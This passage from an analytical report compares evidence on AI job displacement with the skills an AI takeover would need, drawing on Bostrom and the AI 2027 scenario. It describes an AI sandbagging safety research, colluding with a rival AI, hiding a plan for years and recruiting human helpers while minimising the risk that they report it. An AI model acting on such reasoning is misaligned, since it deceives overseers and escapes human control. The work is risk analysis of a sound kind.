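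So more training on mathematics probably won't give a model good judgement, but other training might. One weakness in this evidence is that AI judges also scored the open-ended answers, and they may give high scores to the same kinds of answers as the reward model does.

On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did, so people would reject at least 65% of the work it accepted. A model trained against that judge would mostly earn rewards for unacceptable work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen Team, concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. Developers have to keep improving their checks, even for coding.

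### Which gaps would close if companies tried?

Paleka's account implies that the lag in other skills is temporary and could end within a year or two of companies changing their priorities. AI's rapid progress in using a computer fits this, as does the fact that office work improved more than coding between two recent Claude models. The account applies best to work that ends in something a person can inspect, such as a spreadsheet, a contract or a floor plan. Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance. Doing this for a spreadsheet is expensive but possible.

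Preparation helps much less when the result takes years or depends mostly on other people. This includes much of management, strategy and choosing research directions, where METR found AI's work of no use. Checkability implies that these skills will lag for a long time even if companies work hard on them. It also implies that stealth will lag behind other hacking skills, because an intruder can't reliably tell whether it has been noticed.

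Greenblatt's impression is that AI's judgement is improving, but substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. He suspects that, outside fields AI has practised heavily, its judgement depends mostly on the first stage of training, which uses general text. He estimates that progress in that stage is perhaps a half to a third as fast as AI's overall progress.

AI can also be improving at tasks that are hard to check even when visible progress is slow. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* warns that skills like coming up with research ideas may build up before they make models noticeably more useful, and then seem to appear suddenly. Its author has been building benchmarks that measure partial progress on these tasks. Without such benchmarks, it is difficult to tell a skill that has stalled from one that is about to become useful.

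## Has job displacement followed the same pattern?

If AI's lead in coding is displacing workers, job losses should appear early at software companies, which have used strong AI tools for years. There were some signs of this by late 2026, when programmers were producing far more code and at least one AI company was hiring a much smaller share of juniors. But a large study of software teams found no clear fall in employment. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, a level that the Federal Reserve associates with full employment, according to Fortune (2026).

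Debates about AI and jobs often mix up four measures: exposure, productivity, hiring and total employment. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, or that people already use it for. Productivity is how much each worker produces. A job can be highly exposed without any change in the other three measures, and a company can stop hiring juniors years before its workforce shrinks.

Software jobs are rated only slightly more exposed to AI than office jobs. In a March 2026 study, Anthropic used earlier ratings that put 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs within reach of a language model, against 90% in office and administrative jobs. Its economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, then checked which tasks people used Claude for. In most fields, these were only a fraction of the tasks AI could do (Fortune, 2026). They could see only Claude's users, so they missed work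 that people did with other companies' models.

### More code, but not much more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's internal records and public traces of AI use to work out when each developer adopted an AI tool, then compared that developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing developers within the same week would have been less reliable because many who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

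The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, later agents write code alongside the developer, and the newest agents work alone on a task. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What developers produced | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
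| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is:

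Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution (σ) between the amount of code (X) and human effort (H) is 0.25, so ρ is −3. If the amount of code doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, output rises by only 26%. The study's full model has several stages, and newer agents also help with later ones, so the real ceiling could rise.

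The team also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in two of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and their data exclude most of the software that companies build for their own use.

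Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They used about 300 million records of code changes, project tasks and calendar events from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They assumed that without AI, all the firms would have followed similar paths. They think this is reasonable because security checks and legal approval delay adoption more at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to growth. If fast-growing firms did buy the tools sooner, the comparison would overstate AI's benefits.

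Firms that adopted agents wrote 30% more lines of code. They finished slightly more tasks and projects, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. Tasks didn't seem to get longer, so longer tasks probably aren't hiding an increase in output. Much of the gain was lost in review. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and asked for revisions to a larger share of the code. Having more code to read could explain some of this, but the extra revisions suggest that the code was also worse.

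Demirer and colleagues found a much larger increase in code partly because they measured individuals who had started using a tool. Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including engineers who rarely used it.

Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on jobs. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but for engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. AI agents have therefore not caused a collapse in engineering jobs at these firms, but they could have cut one in ten.

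### Junior hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic, where METR thinks AI is already speeding up research, is an extreme case. The company's report on its own workforce draws on internal data and 17 interviews. Juniors fell from 27% of its new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% by 2026, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an April survey, about one in three of Anthropic's machine learning managers and one in five of its software engineering managers said AI had already led them to cut back on hiring.

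Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and its technical hiring grew overall. But the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, so the company hired fewer juniors than before unless technical hiring at least tripled.

Output per person also rose most in coding. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, commits per engineer grew 5.1-fold, contracts per legal worker 3.1-fold and deals per salesperson 1.7-fold, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Demand for Claude was growing very fast, so each salesperson would probably have closed more deals even without AI. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* notes that the report lists causes besides AI.

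By August, agents directed by Anthropic staff were working six times as many hours as the staff themselves. Business Today reports that the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Human attention was limiting output there, much as code review was at other firms.

Some of the fall in junior hiring may have nothing to do with AI. A famous company with plenty of applicants can choose experienced engineers, and one growing this fast may need people who can work without much training. The report also warns that most employers couldn't copy many of Anthropic's practices.

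### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence beyond software comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a US payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracks employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

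Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15% in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

Across all ages, employment rose by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed group. The young workers' losses have little effect on the total because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample. About 57% of their jobs were in the two most exposed groups, so the 21-point difference in growth amounts to less than about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample.

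Employers created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where people use it to assist with their own work. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so AI may be affecting entry-level jobs well beyond software. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, uses customer service as one of its two examples.

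Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and don't prove that AI caused the gap. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging at times before ChatGPT. The most serious problem is that education may explain part of the gap. Employment at ages 22 to 25 grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. When the team accounted for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, the gap fell to 9.1 points and was barely significant. When they also accounted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8.0 points and no longer significant.

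This could mean that graduates have had a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI. But it could also be an effect of AI, because models are best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that degrees teach. Accounting for education would then remove part of the effect the team wants to measure.

### Did remote work cause the fall?

Remote work may explain much of the fall in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners from a distance, so they may prefer experienced workers. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, UK, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025.

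Remote work and AI affect mostly the same occupations, which makes their effects hard to separate. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order.

When Lambert and Schindler tested exposure to remote work and to AI separately, each seemed to explain a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires in high-exposure occupations relative to low-exposure ones. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI mostly disappeared. For example, by 2025 about one in 20 new hires in financial analysis went to a senior worker instead of a junior one, relative to construction carpentry.

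The timing is also evidence against AI as the original cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Federal Reserve researchers estimate remote work could account for up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. According to Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

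When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, the 17.9-point difference fell only to 15.2. The studies may disagree because Lambert and Schindler look at the mix of junior and senior hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in jobs up to June 2026. Coding agents became much more capable during that last year, so a study that ended in 2025 would miss most of their effect.

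The gap kept widening long after the main shift to remote work, which fits AI better as an explanation, although remote work could have delayed effects. Lambert and Schindler don't claim to rule out a large effect of AI. Most likely, remote work started the decline and AI has added to it since, but nobody has convincingly measured AI's share.

### Freelancers

Freelance work can respond to AI faster than payroll jobs, because a client who no longer needs a translator stops posting translation jobs. An early study of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023 found that demand for easily automated work fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

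Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, tracked 49,610 freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026 on Upwork, the marketplace behind the Remote Labor Index. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. AI may therefore make workers more interchangeable and weaken their bargaining position well before it replaces them.

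Counts of Upwork postings show bigger falls. In 2025, postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation, according to figures from the data company Vollna reported by Huxiu, a Chinese business site. Writing fell most, even though AI is more advanced at coding. Many clients with small jobs probably need only adequate text, which a chatbot can provide. Upwork said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

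Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but the whole market fell by 19.1%, so entry-level projects fell by about 13% relative to the market. These counts have no comparison group, and some clients may have moved to other sites or cut their spending for reasons unrelated to AI.

Some freelance work is growing. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Upwork (2026) had reported in July that contracts for AI-generated creative work rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Contracts for experts who use AI in established professions grew by 72%, and their earnings rose by 22%. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work. Larger budgets on AI-related projects also don't show whether clients spent more on freelancers overall.

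Most of these figures also predate the latest models. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% in July to 41.3% in November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, so the effect of this improvement on demand has hardly had time to appear.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

US employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* cites a widely shared claim of 55,000 for all of 2025. If the two counts are comparable, the monthly rate more than tripled.

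Employers choose which reason to give, and nobody checks it. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI made it more efficient. Another may leave out AI to avoid bad publicity. The count could therefore be too high or too low, and part of the rise may only mean that employers blame AI more often.

The count also misses reduced hiring, which seems to be the main way AI is affecting young workers, because a company that never advertises a junior post doesn't report a job cut. It doesn't account for new jobs or for laid-off workers who found other work. The United States has roughly 160 million employed people, so 100,000 cuts are about 0.06% of jobs.

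### Why firms lag behind the technology

US firms have adopted AI much more slowly than it has improved. The Census Bureau changed its regular survey question about firms' AI use in November 2025, so figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. Among surveys that asked the same question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, half of firms would use AI by about 2031, although adoption could easily speed up. The measure is also crude, because a firm where a few people use a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated a department.

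A firm can use AI without changing much. Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who advises Upwork, said that most firms in his team's survey of nearly 6,000 executives reported little measurable impact from AI.

The Argument gives several reasons for the delay. When one person works faster, colleagues who depend on that work have to speed up too. A doctor's office that replaces its scheduler with AI still needs permission to handle patients' records. A company has to describe a complicated process in detail before handing it to AI, and often has to reorganise. Technology companies are used to deploying new systems, which may be one reason software engineers felt the effects early.

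Higher productivity can also increase demand for workers. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who spent less time counting notes and more time selling services. If cheaper software leads companies to order much more of it, they could need as many engineers as before.

Low displacement is therefore weak evidence that AI can't do the work. Firms may not yet have reorganised to use models that could do it, or models may still fail at too many whole jobs, as the tests of freelance and office work suggest. Employment figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The payroll data also end in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

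The employment figures count against the fastest forecasts, but they don't refute them. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to as much as 20% within five years, or by 2030. Garicano, in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, sees no sign of this yet, with unemployment at 4.1%, half a point above its level when ChatGPT came out.

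Slow adoption matters more for the order of events than for judging what AI can do. Economy-wide displacement requires employers to change how they work, so it lags AI's ability to do the jobs, however good the models are. Hacking faces much less delay. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need a company to redesign its procedures around them. If AI became equally good at hacking and office work on the same day, the effects of hacking could appear within days, while the effects on jobs would probably take years.

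By December 2026, two models had taken control of AISI's hardened network, but US unemployment had been close to 4% that year. AI therefore acquired at least one skill useful for a takeover before it displaced workers on a large scale. A new model could close the gap between AI's hacking and office skills within months, but firms would still have to reorganise before mass displacement could happen.

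## Which skills would a takeover need, and which does AI have?

An AI system that controls a company's network for a weekend is still far from controlling a society. How far depends on which other skills a takeover needs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book, named six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI system that wanted to control the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on that chapter, summarises what each is for:

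- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
- Strategizing: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: winning support and talking its way out of human control.
- Hacking: stealing computers, money and infrastructure.
- Technology research: creating weapons and surveillance.
- Economic productivity: earning money to pay for the rest.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. An AI that breaks into a hardened network in 15 hours outperforms most human experts, but it doesn't outperform all the world's security staff combined.

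He also imagines the AI becoming strong at nearly everything before it acts. Researchers build a system that is good at improving itself, and the system takes over that work and perhaps develops whatever superpowers it still lacks. It then makes a long-term plan in secret and later carries it out openly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise discusses takeover by AI systems whose combined thinking ability far exceeds humanity's. Neither describes a takeover by a system with skills as uneven as those of today's AI.

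Bostrom thinks a few narrow strengths could eventually be enough for a patient, well-coordinated system with no opponents to take over much of the reachable universe. He thinks present-day human intelligence would also be enough under those conditions. An AI that first had to get past eight billion people would be in a very different position.

### The route in *AI 2027*

The most detailed recent account of a takeover is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. One of its writers used to work at OpenAI, and the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. It has two endings. In the one that leads to takeover, the main steps are:

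| Date | What the best AI can do | Jobs and control |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Nearly matches top experts at research engineering; could copy itself onto hacked servers | OpenBrain keeps it in-house |
| March 2027 | Does any coding task in AI research better than the best programmer | People still choose the research directions |
| July 2027 | A cheaper version does many remote jobs | Firms almost stop hiring new programmers |
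| September 2027 | Does AI research better than any person | It has goals its developers didn't intend |
| December 2027 | Beats the best people at every mental task | Probably people's last chance to keep control |
| 2028 | Directs the building of robot factories | Many people lose their jobs |
| Mid-2030 | Runs a robot economy | It kills almost everyone with biological weapons |

Agent-4, the system that OpenBrain uses in September 2027, doesn't try to escape, because the company keeps giving it more responsibility, including for the company's cybersecurity. Its main project is to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to it. One warning sign is that some of Agent-4's safety research improves when staff add random noise to its workings, which suggests that it had been doing that research badly on purpose. A committee of company and government representatives still votes 6–4 to keep using it,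 partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

Agent-5 then wins over officials with excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. AI 2027 suggests this part of the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

Hacking, the takeover skill with the strongest evidence today, therefore plays little direct part in this route. It matters mainly as one reason OpenBrain trusts Agent-4 with security. The takeover relies much more on AI research and on the ability to keep a plan hidden for almost three years.

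In the scenario, the AI escapes human control before most people lose their jobs, but it doesn't openly seize power until long after. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it waits until displaced workers have built its factories.

The gap between takeover and job displacement almost disappears if only skills count. The short version of AI 2027 has a superhuman remote worker, able to do any job that people do on a computer, arriving between August and November 2027, at most a few months before people lose control. In the scenario, jobs disappear later because firms take time to change and because OpenBrain holds back its best systems.

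So far, AI research is speeding up roughly as the scenario imagined. In the scenario, AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that algorithms account for half of all AI progress and computing power for the rest, so the overall pace would double. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was also about double, though METR didn't attribute all of that to AI. However, the dramatic part of the scenario only begins at that doubling, and OpenAI wrote in September that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Kokotajlo and colleagues also considered 2027 the single most likely year, not a certainty, and in July 2025 they moved their median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later.

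### What developers watch for

AI companies list dangerous skills in their safety frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These lists can change, as OpenAI's has. Its first version, from December 2023, tracked hacking, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It no longer tracks persuasion. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company now treats some other skills as research topics, including a model's ability to conceal what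 it can do, copy itself or prevent people from shutting it down. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that researchers understand these areas less well or lack good tests for them.

Because risks must be measurable, the tracked list leans towards the checkable skills that AI learns fastest. A company can measure hacking by giving a model a practice network, but nobody has a comparable test of planning over several years. A takeover might depend on skills the list leaves out. Mass job loss would probably not qualify either, since it is neither instantaneous nor clearly irreversible.

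### How the six skills compare with the evidence

The table compares AI with skilled people on each of Bostrom's skills, a much lower standard than his. "Ahead" means the best models match or beat skilled people on most published tests, and "behind" means they usually fall short.

| Skill | Tracked by OpenAI since 2025? | AI in late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Ahead | Took over a hardened simulated network in every finished run |
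| Intelligence amplification | Yes | Mixed | Strong at research engineering, but people supply most of the ideas |
| Social manipulation | No (tracked in 2023) | Mixed | Out-argues champion debaters in short chats, but the effect mostly fades |
| Technology research | Biological and chemical weapons only | Mixed | Solves research-level mathematics, but mid-2025 models gave novices no clear help in a laboratory |
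| Economic productivity | No | Behind | Fails most freelance projects, though its success rate is rising fast |
| Strategizing | No | Behind | Shop agents lost track of their own rules within months |

AI is clearly ahead at only one of the six skills. The rating for strategizing has the weakest support, because it rests on a few shops run by models that were not the best available. Bengio and colleagues' broader review from February 2026 is consistent with that rating, since it found that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in long tasks.

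### A few skills or nearly all of them?

One argument that takeover skills will come first is that a takeover might need only a handful of skills, each at a very high level. Economy-wide job displacement needs AI to be adequate at nearly everything people are paid to do, including nursing, plumbing and calming an angry customer. AI that is strongest in hacking and AI research, and weaker elsewhere, fits the requirements of a takeover much better than those of economy-wide displacement.

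A simple model shows when this argument works. Let aᵢ be the date when AI becomes adequate at skill i, and hᵢ the extra time it needs to become extremely good at it. Then:

takeover skills arrive = latest (aᵢ + hᵢ) among the skills a takeover needs

displacement becomes possible = latest aᵢ among nearly all skills used in paid work

Suppose, with invented dates, that a takeover needs only hacking and AI research. AI is adequate at both by 2027 and extremely good by 2029, but is not adequate at the last job skill until 2035. It would then have the takeover skills six years before it could displace workers. If a takeover also needs long-term planning, and AI becomes adequate at that in 2034 and extremely good in 2037, it would have the takeover skills two years after it could displace workers.

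Adding one skill that AI learns slowly reversed the order. If a takeover needs a very high level of the skill that AI learns last, AI can't acquire all the takeover skills first. So the number of skills AI is good at today matters less than whether a takeover needs strategic planning or another skill that AI learns equally slowly.

Slow adoption, however, delays job displacement. If firms need five years to reorganise after AI can do their work, displacement in the second example happens in 2040, three years after AI acquires the takeover skills. So even if AI learns to do most jobs before it acquires the skills for a takeover, it could use those skills before it displaces most workers.

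An AI that relied on one narrow skill to take over would be vulnerable because people could change the rules in the area where it was winning. In the reading group's comments on *Superintelligence 8*, about Bostrom's book, one reader worried about an AI so good at trading shares that it gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before accepting such dominance, and would make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper. That reply may underestimate how hard it is to close markets that pensions depend on.

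### Planning in secret, without practice

A takeover like the one in *AI 2027* requires the AI to hide a plan for years. The longest typical attack run in AISI's tests lasted less than two days, and no one was watching for intruders. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so a long plan has to continue after the model that made it is retired.

Agent-4 solves this by building a loyal successor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that there is no widely accepted way to align advanced AI systems with what their developers want. A scheming system would face much the same problem in making its successor share its goals, and would have to solve it without its developers noticing. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working on this at 60 times human speed. Today's models have nothing like that capacity, though copies of the same model might cooperate without solving this problem.

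There is some evidence that models are getting better at one part of concealment. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use. A system that recognises tests can behave well in them and differently elsewhere, whether or not it has a long-term plan. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the worrying version, in which a misaligned system pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can gain power later. However, deceiving many monitors over months is a much harder skill than recognising a test, which takes seconds.

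The AI also can't practise a takeover thousands of times, the way it practises coding, because a takeover happens once. It could rehearse parts of the plan, such as breaking into networks or persuading individuals, but no rehearsal would show how a government or an army would respond.

A failed attempt also makes the next one harder, mainly when people recognise the failure as serious. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI named the Hugging Face break-in as one of two developments that had made stronger monitoring and containment more urgent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company is also rewriting its safety framework and has added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. An AI whose failed attempts looked like ordinary bugs could learn from them without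 making later attempts much harder.

### Hands, chips and electricity

AI systems run on chips in data centres that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people maintain all of it. An AI that harmed those people, or frightened them into leaving, could soon lose the computers it runs on. By December 2027 in the scenario, Agent-5 is already better than people at every mental task, but it judges that they could still "pull the plug".

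In the scenario, robots end this dependence. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to tell human workers how to build factories it has designed, and by the end of 2028 those factories make a million robots a month. The robot maker AgiBot, by comparison, had made about 10,000 in total. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend the speed by pointing to the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make tanks and planes, and to today's car plants, which produce about their own weight in cars in under a year. Both comparisons involve products that engineers already knew how to mass-produce. Even a very intelligent designer would have to find out by trial and error what goes wrong on a new production line.

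A takeover that kills or removes people therefore can't come long before displacement, because robots would first have to do the work that keeps the machines running. But lasting control over people doesn't require killing them. Dictators rely on people who keep the power stations running because of pay, fear or habit, and an AI system that controlled payments, communications and surveillance might get the same cooperation. Such a takeover could happen while nearly everyone still had a job.

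### Opponents, including other AI systems

Workers replaced by AI may object, but they can seldom stop their employer from buying the software. A takeover attempt would face governments, armies and security teams trying to defeat it, so the skill it needs would depend on theirs. Their skill is also improving, partly because they can use AI.

Robin Hanson grants on Overcoming Bias that an AI far better than all others at military and security uses of code could destabilise the balance of power. But he thinks a brilliant AI coder is much less of a problem if many firms sell similar ones to most customers. If the lead in hacking passes from firm to firm every few months, no single system keeps an advantage for long.

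Hanson's argument depends on how quickly defenders get strong tools and use them. In 2026 the leading firms gave their best hacking models to selected organisations first, so skill was less widespread than Hanson assumes. Widespread skill would also give attackers the same tools, and a hospital that takes six months to install a fix is vulnerable to a model that is six months old. The argument is strongest against a sudden seizure of power by one AI system, and it gives little reassurance about many weakly defended computer systems failing at once.

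An AI attempting a takeover might also get help from other AI systems. In the scenario AI 2027, only the Chinese system understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two have different goals but agree to support each other against people. Agent-4, which is supposed to monitor Agent-5, also sides with it. The US and China later replace their systems with a shared successor that they believe serves everyone, but it serves the two AIs.

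AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a closer race, with two rival American companies only a month behind OpenBrain. That resembles the real industry better than a single dominant company does. One of the least tested questions is whether competing AI systems would expose each other or make deals. The 700 agents that worked together on the Hugging Face attack all came from one company, so the attack is weak evidence about cooperation between rivals.

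### Does more capability bring more power?

All the lists so far depend on the assumption that a sufficiently able system could turn its ability into power. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject this assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. They would therefore limit what AI systems can access, using audits, monitoring, fail-safes and the rule that software gets only the permissions it needs.

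*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by computer scientist Ernest Davis, who made a related objection to Bostrom. Bostrom argues that a small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that the much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. Elephants, for example, are far more intelligent than mice but don't rule them.

The elephant example shows that intelligence isn't always enough, but AI systems are in a better position than elephants. They start with most of what humanity has written down, and they already use tools. Hacking skill also gives power unusually directly, because an agent that breaks into a server controls it. Controlling a bank's computers doesn't give the same control over the bank, which can reverse payments, call the police or switch to paper.

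The more serious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people may hand over the power voluntarily. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, expects the profit motive and the race between the US and China to push AI past obstacles to its adoption. Agent-5 gains most of its power from permissions that officials give it because it is useful. A takeover that depends on such permissions can't happen long before adoption, because a system that few organisations rely on has few permissions to abuse. But governments and AI companies could adopt AI much earlier than hospitals and builders, and their permissions matter most.

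### Can people supply the missing skills?

An AI system doesn't need every skill itself if it can pay, persuade or deceive people who have them. In an invented example, a takeover needs five skills, and the AI's chance of success at each is 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five work is their product:

P = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.04

| Change | Chance that all five work |
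|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| The three strong skills become perfect | 6% |
| People supply the 0.3 skill at 0.8 | 12% |
| People supply the 0.2 skill at 0.8 | 17% |
| People supply both weak skills at 0.8 | 47% |

A takeover attempt becomes more than ten times as likely to succeed if AI gets the two skills it is weak at from others, but perfecting the skills it is already good at barely helps. A further jump in hacking ability might therefore matter less than a modest improvement in recruiting and managing people.

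In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, a reader suggests that an AI extremely good at social manipulation could get human researchers to improve it. An AI with plenty of money might need only ordinary social skills to do the same, and it could get the money by hacking. On this view, an AI with nearly any one of Bostrom's superpowers could use it to gain the others.

The AI shop manager Luna has already done some of this on a small scale by hiring its own staff. But Andon Labs was their legal employer, they knew they worked for an AI, and the work was harmless. Finding people to build a weapon or sabotage a power grid would be much harder.

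Borrowing also exposes the plan, because anyone who knows about it can report it. Suppose each knowing helper has a 5% chance of reporting it. With ten helpers, the chance that nobody reports is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and the 47% falls to 28%. With 50 helpers, the 47% falls to under 4%, lower than if the AI had worked alone. Borrowing therefore works best with few helpers, or with helpers who don't know what they are part of, like the workers who build Agent-5's factories and think they have joined an economic boom.

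A government could be a more useful helper to an AI than any number of individuals, because it could offer chips, electricity, laboratories and secrecy, which would cover most of the gaps in the table of skills. In *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies worry mainly that a rogue system might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary for protection.

Strategy is the most awkward skill for AI to borrow from people, because whoever supplies it may end up in charge. If a general or a company executive makes the plan and AI systems do the hacking and research, the result may be a human seizure of power with AI's help. AI 2027 treats this as a separate danger, warning that a small group with complete control over superhuman AI could take total power. Such a seizure would need less from AI than an AI takeover would, since people would provide the planning, judgement and legal authority.

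## Would strength in AI research quickly spread to everything else?

An AI system that lacks a skill needed for a takeover might not have to rely on people for it, because AI research could produce a successor that has it. If AI soon automates that research, and the research quickly makes AI good at all kinds of work, AI could gain the skills for a takeover and the skills for most jobs within months of each other. AI's uneven skills today would then be a poor guide to which it gains first.

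The argument has three steps:

1. AI takes over AI research from people.
2. Automated research improves algorithms so fast that AI progress speeds up and keeps speeding up.
3. Companies use the better algorithms to train AI in every skill it still lacks, from management to robotics.

Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Naam doubts that AI is close to taking over research. Several groups of economists doubt that the acceleration would sustain itself, and Robin Hanson doubts that AI's gains in coding and mathematics would carry over to most other work.

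### Why the spread could be fast

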